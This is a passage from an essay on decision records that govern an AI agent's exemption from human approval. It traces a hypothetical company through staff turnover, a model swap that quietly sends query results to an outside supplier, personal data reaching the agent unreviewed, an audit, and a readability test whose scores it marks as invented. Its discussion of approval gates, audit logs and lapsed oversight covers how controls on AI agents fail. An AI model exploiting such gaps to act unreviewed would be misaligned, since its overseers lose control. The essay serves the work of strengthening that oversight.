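| Options rejected | Staff at a Swedish company asked for this section when they adopted ADRs | That successors would use it |
| Strongest objection | Only 36% of the designers Tang and colleagues surveyed often documented weaknesses | That a compulsory field would produce honest objections |
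| What the decision does not permit | None of the 25 platform statements Brandes read explained this in its own words | That readers benefit from it |
| Owner, by role | In Rao and Argote's experiment, clear roles and routines reduced the damage from turnover | That naming a post in a file has a similar effect |
| Review date | In an Ontario trial, making removal the default cut unnecessary catheter use by 1.7 days per patient | That this works for decisions nobody sees every day |
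| Route of challenge | None of the same 25 statements named one | That naming one leads to better decisions |

The review date has the best support, a randomised trial, but that trial was about urinary catheters. Most of the other findings show that people omit or lose something, which doesn't prove that adding a field solves the problem. Longer templates can also feel cluttered, as one student in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment complained. A ten-field record is probably worth writing only for serious exemptions.

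To compare methods, suppose the company had kept only one of these: the agent's log, the ADR shown earlier, a habit of handover conversations, or record 7. The ADR is good, and a careful writer could add the missing items to it.

### Year 1: the approver leaves

Osei leaves in November. The log shows that queries have run without approval since 3 March and that Osei's account changed the rule, but that isn't enough for the successor to justify keeping or ending the exemption. The ADR records the shortage of reviewers, the doubt about whether they were reading the requests, and the condition about personal data. It omits the rejected options, so the successor may waste a week planning a list of exempt tables.

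A conversation is the most useful of the four at this point. The successor asks which table worried Osei most, and Osei names the list of supplier prices. Osei had considered keeping approval for that table but hadn't wanted an argument about it. People rarely write such things down, and it isn't in record 7.

However, the successor has to think of the question, and much can be lost even when both sides try. In nurse handovers described by HealthManagement (2013), a third of the 263 active medical issues were never mentioned and only a quarter were presented adequately. Outgoing and incoming nurses' ratings of the handovers were unrelated, so a feeling that a handover went well may be a poor guide to whether it did. Structure helps somewhat. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* reports that physicians remembered 16% more key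 information after their hospital introduced a structured handover. The researchers tested them 15 minutes after the handover, whereas Osei's successor may need to remember for years.

Record 7 gives the successor the contents of the ADR, the rejected options, the objection and its answer, and someone to write to. If the company also kept conversations, the successor could see Osei's dated remark about the price list, which would otherwise be lost when Osei left.

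### Year 2: a new model and an assumption nobody noticed

In year 2, the company replaces the agent's model. Model A ran on the company's own servers, and its replacement runs on an outside supplier's. From then on, every query result, including the price list, leaves the company. Nobody wrote down "results stay on our servers" in year 1, because nobody there had imagined an agent that worked any other way.

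Record 7 helps only a little. The change of model triggers a review, and the security manager sees that the approval counts came from model A and so are weak evidence about the new one. The manager requires approval again for two weeks, finds the new model's queries harmless, confirms that both conditions still hold, and renews the exemption. The price list is still going to the supplier, even though the manager has followed the record at every step.

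The ADR doesn't name the model or any event that should prompt a review, so nobody reconsiders the exemption. A log may at least show that the model changed. Zhao and colleagues say that to check a claim that the agent in use is the documented one, an auditor needs records of each run that identify the model, the versions of its tool descriptions, and controls such as approval gates. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, similarly proposes storing the model, prompt, policy and workflow versions with each decision. Either set of records would have shown the new model, but not necessarily that data now left the company. The successor who had heard Osei's worry about the price list would have had the best chance of objecting, if somebody had mentioned the new supplier.

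Five months later, a company lawyer reading the supplier's contract asks what data the agent sends. The company can use the log to work out which tables the supplier received data from. It limits what the agent can query and writes record 15, which replaces record 7 and adds a third condition: "Query results go only to servers that our contracts cover."

A longer template would not have prevented this, because nobody knew there was anything to enter. An open question on the review form might have helped, such as "What has changed about how the agent works?" But a hurried reviewer could have answered "new model" and moved on.

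### Year 3: personal data enters the copy

By October of year 3, everyone who took part in the original decision has left. The database team loads two tables of customer-support tickets into the copy for a reporting project. The tickets contain names and telephone numbers.

In the log, the agent's queries to these tables look like any others. At the company that relies on handovers, the explanation has passed through several people and has probably been reduced to "it's read-only, so it's harmless". The ADR contains the exact condition that has failed, and anyone who opened it would see the problem within minutes, but it is in a wiki that the database team never reads. *Lore* warns that ADRs kept as separate files routinely go stale.

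At the company with the record, the script that loads tables includes a note about the exemption, but the engineer is in a hurry and scrolls past it. On Sunday, the privacy team's scan flags both tables. The next morning, the company starts requiring approval for queries on them again, after the agent has run 212 unreviewed queries over six days.

The scan caught the problem, and a company with an ADR could have run the same scan. The record made a difference in year 1, when Osei had to answer the privacy officer's objection and arranged the scan as part of that answer. The ADR's writer had noticed the same gap but left it open. The scan could also have failed, for instance if the tickets had identified customers only by first name and a description of their problem.

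The security manager then shortens the time between reviews. In Sarker's framework, the interval is roughly a constant divided by the product of four numbers: how often the relevant facts change, how much the changes matter, how much depends on those facts, and how uncertain their interpretation is. If the database team now adds tables three times as often and nothing else has changed, a 12-month interval becomes 4 months. Nobody has tested this in practice, and an organisation would have to estimate all four numbers, but the formula gives a sensible reason to review some exemptions more often than others.

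### Year 4: the team disappears

In year 4, the company merges security with infrastructure, eliminates the security manager's job and sends the reviewers to other departments. Staff have two weeks to hand over their work, and management has not yet decided who should receive it. The company that relies on conversations to preserve the reasons for its decision loses nearly all of them at once.

The agent keeps running queries. *Who Can Say No?* points out that an agent stores an instruction without its purpose and keeps running after the person who gave the instruction has moved on. It cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. The survey was conducted for a vendor of control tools, and the paper advises treating its figures as rough. At the database company, the log shows nothing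 unusual, and the ADR is still marked "accepted" with no owner or end date.

The post that owns the record no longer exists. *Who Can Say No?* argues for naming a person instead of a title, so that people can later ask that person why they made the decision. But Osei, whom the record names, left more than two years ago. Neither the name nor the post helps the company this time, though both are worth recording because they serve different purposes.

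The review date does help. When no one renews the exemption by then, the approval requirement returns. There are no reviewers, so the agent's work stops for two days. The head of the merged department looks for the cause, finds the record and takes over the exemption. A warning sent to the privacy officer a month earlier would have prevented the stoppage.

### Year 5: an auditor objects

An auditor working for a large customer asks why the company stopped checking the queries and whether the agent has ever read personal data without approval.

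Nobody can use the log to answer the question about reasons. The company that relied on handovers can offer only a third-hand recollection, which the auditor has little reason to trust. The ADR gives a reason from year 1, but it also shows that the company foresaw the danger from new tables and had not decided who would watch for it. The auditor learns from the record how the company answered that objection. The auditor then asks the privacy officer for a separate copy of the objection and checks the record's date in version control. The company deleted the original approval log long ago, so the auditor can't verify the 99.4%.

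For the question about personal data, Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it undecidable. The database server's log and the privacy team's scans together show 212 unreviewed queries to tables that held personal data, which contradicts any claim that there were none. With the server's log alone, the claim would be undecidable, because the auditor would know which tables the agent had read but not what they contained at the time.

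The company then makes a narrower claim, that outside those six days the agent never ran an unreviewed query on a table that held personal data. This claim cannot be decided either, because the scan did not run for four weeks during the reorganisation. The auditor follows Zhao and colleagues' advice on lost logs, naming the missing scans as the evidence that would have settled the claim and reporting the gap as a separate record-keeping failure.

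The auditor's main objection comes from the record, which shows that in year 1 nobody checked whether reviewers were reading the requests they approved. The auditor sends the objection to the privacy officer, who agrees. According to the record, Osei's only reason for deciding against reviewing a sample was that reviewers had no time. The merged department has more staff, so it starts reviewing a sample.

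### Testing records on a newcomer

Anyone can invent a history that favours a particular record format, so a company that wants to know whether its own records work should give them to someone who had no part in the decisions.

Drug companies do something similar with the leaflets in medicine packets. AKPPM's *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), a guideline from Kosovo's medicines regulator, sets out one method. Interviewers write down the answers they expect, then ask two groups of ten people 12 to 15 questions. They assure participants that the test is of the document, not the reader, and participants answer in their own words. For every question, at least 16 of the 20 people must find the information and answer correctly.

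*European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (Raynor and Bryant, 2013) reports this kind of test on a document close to a decision record, the European Medicines Agency's public summary of why it approved a cancer medicine. Ten members of the public looked for 19 points of information, and only six points met the target. All ten found the passage about who had made the decision, but only one understood it. The researchers then rewrote the summary with clearer headings, shorter sentences and plainer words, and tested it on ten new readers. With the new version, 14 points met the target, and nine readers understood who had made the decision. The study covered only one document, but it suggests that readers can find a passage without understanding it, and that rewriting can fix much of the problem.

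An oversight team can do this cheaply by adapting the earlier test of whether people can find a reason. It again uses ten random decisions and 15 minutes for each, but the newcomer now receives the records and the items they cite, so only understanding counts. Someone who remembers the decisions writes down the correct answers first. For each decision, the newcomer has three tasks:

- **Explain:** Why did the company decide this, and what was the best argument against it?
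- **Bound:** Does the decision cover this similar case, and what change would make it invalid?
- **Challenge:** What evidence would justify reversing it, and who should receive that evidence?

For the database exemption, the similar case might be a finance agent that wants to run the same queries. The correct answer is that the exemption doesn't cover it. A complete answer to a task scores 1 and anything else scores 0. These results are invented:

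| Decision | Explain | Bound | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent queries the database copy without approval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No alert for the nightly backup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent resets passwords on its own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Support agent pays refunds under €50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding agent installs approved packages | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitor switched off on test servers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent emails suppliers from a template | 1 | 0 | 1 |
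| Agent restarts servers at night | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finance agent reads old invoices | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated alerts merged into one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **3** |

The newcomer correctly explained that the refunds decision was made because customers had been waiting weeks for small sums. When asked whether the agent could also issue a €40 voucher, the newcomer guessed that it could. The record did not mention vouchers, and the person who remembered the decision said it had never included them. The only contact listed for objections was "the team", so the newcomer couldn't say who should receive one.

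The company should keep the three totals separate, as the leaflet guideline would require. An overall score of 16 out of 30 would not show that the newcomer could usually explain a decision but rarely knew how to challenge it.

Ten cases are enough to reveal a widespread problem. If the newcomer could have challenged 90% of the company's decisions from their records, the chance of succeeding with three or fewer of ten chosen at random would be about 1 in 100,000. But ten cases give only a rough estimate of the problem's extent. With 3 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all decisions the newcomer could have challenged runs from about 7% to 65%.

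Ten records are also too few to show whether a modest change has worked. Suppose the company rewrites its template and the next ten records score 6 for challenge, up from 3. Even if the true share had stayed at 45% throughout, a rise of three or more would happen by chance about one time in eight.

The newcomer may also be unusually quick or careless. A second person could read the same ten records, and if the two often disagree, the scores depend heavily on the reader. Because this test has one person read many records, rather than many people read one document as in the leaflet test, it is a better measure of how clearly the company writes records in general than of whether any particular record is clear. For its few most serious exemptions, the company should ask several people to read the same record.

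A newcomer could score highly even if the record were false or the decision were no longer safe. In year 2, a newcomer could have scored full marks on record 7 while the agent was sending the price list to the supplier, because whoever wrote the expected answers would not have known about that either.
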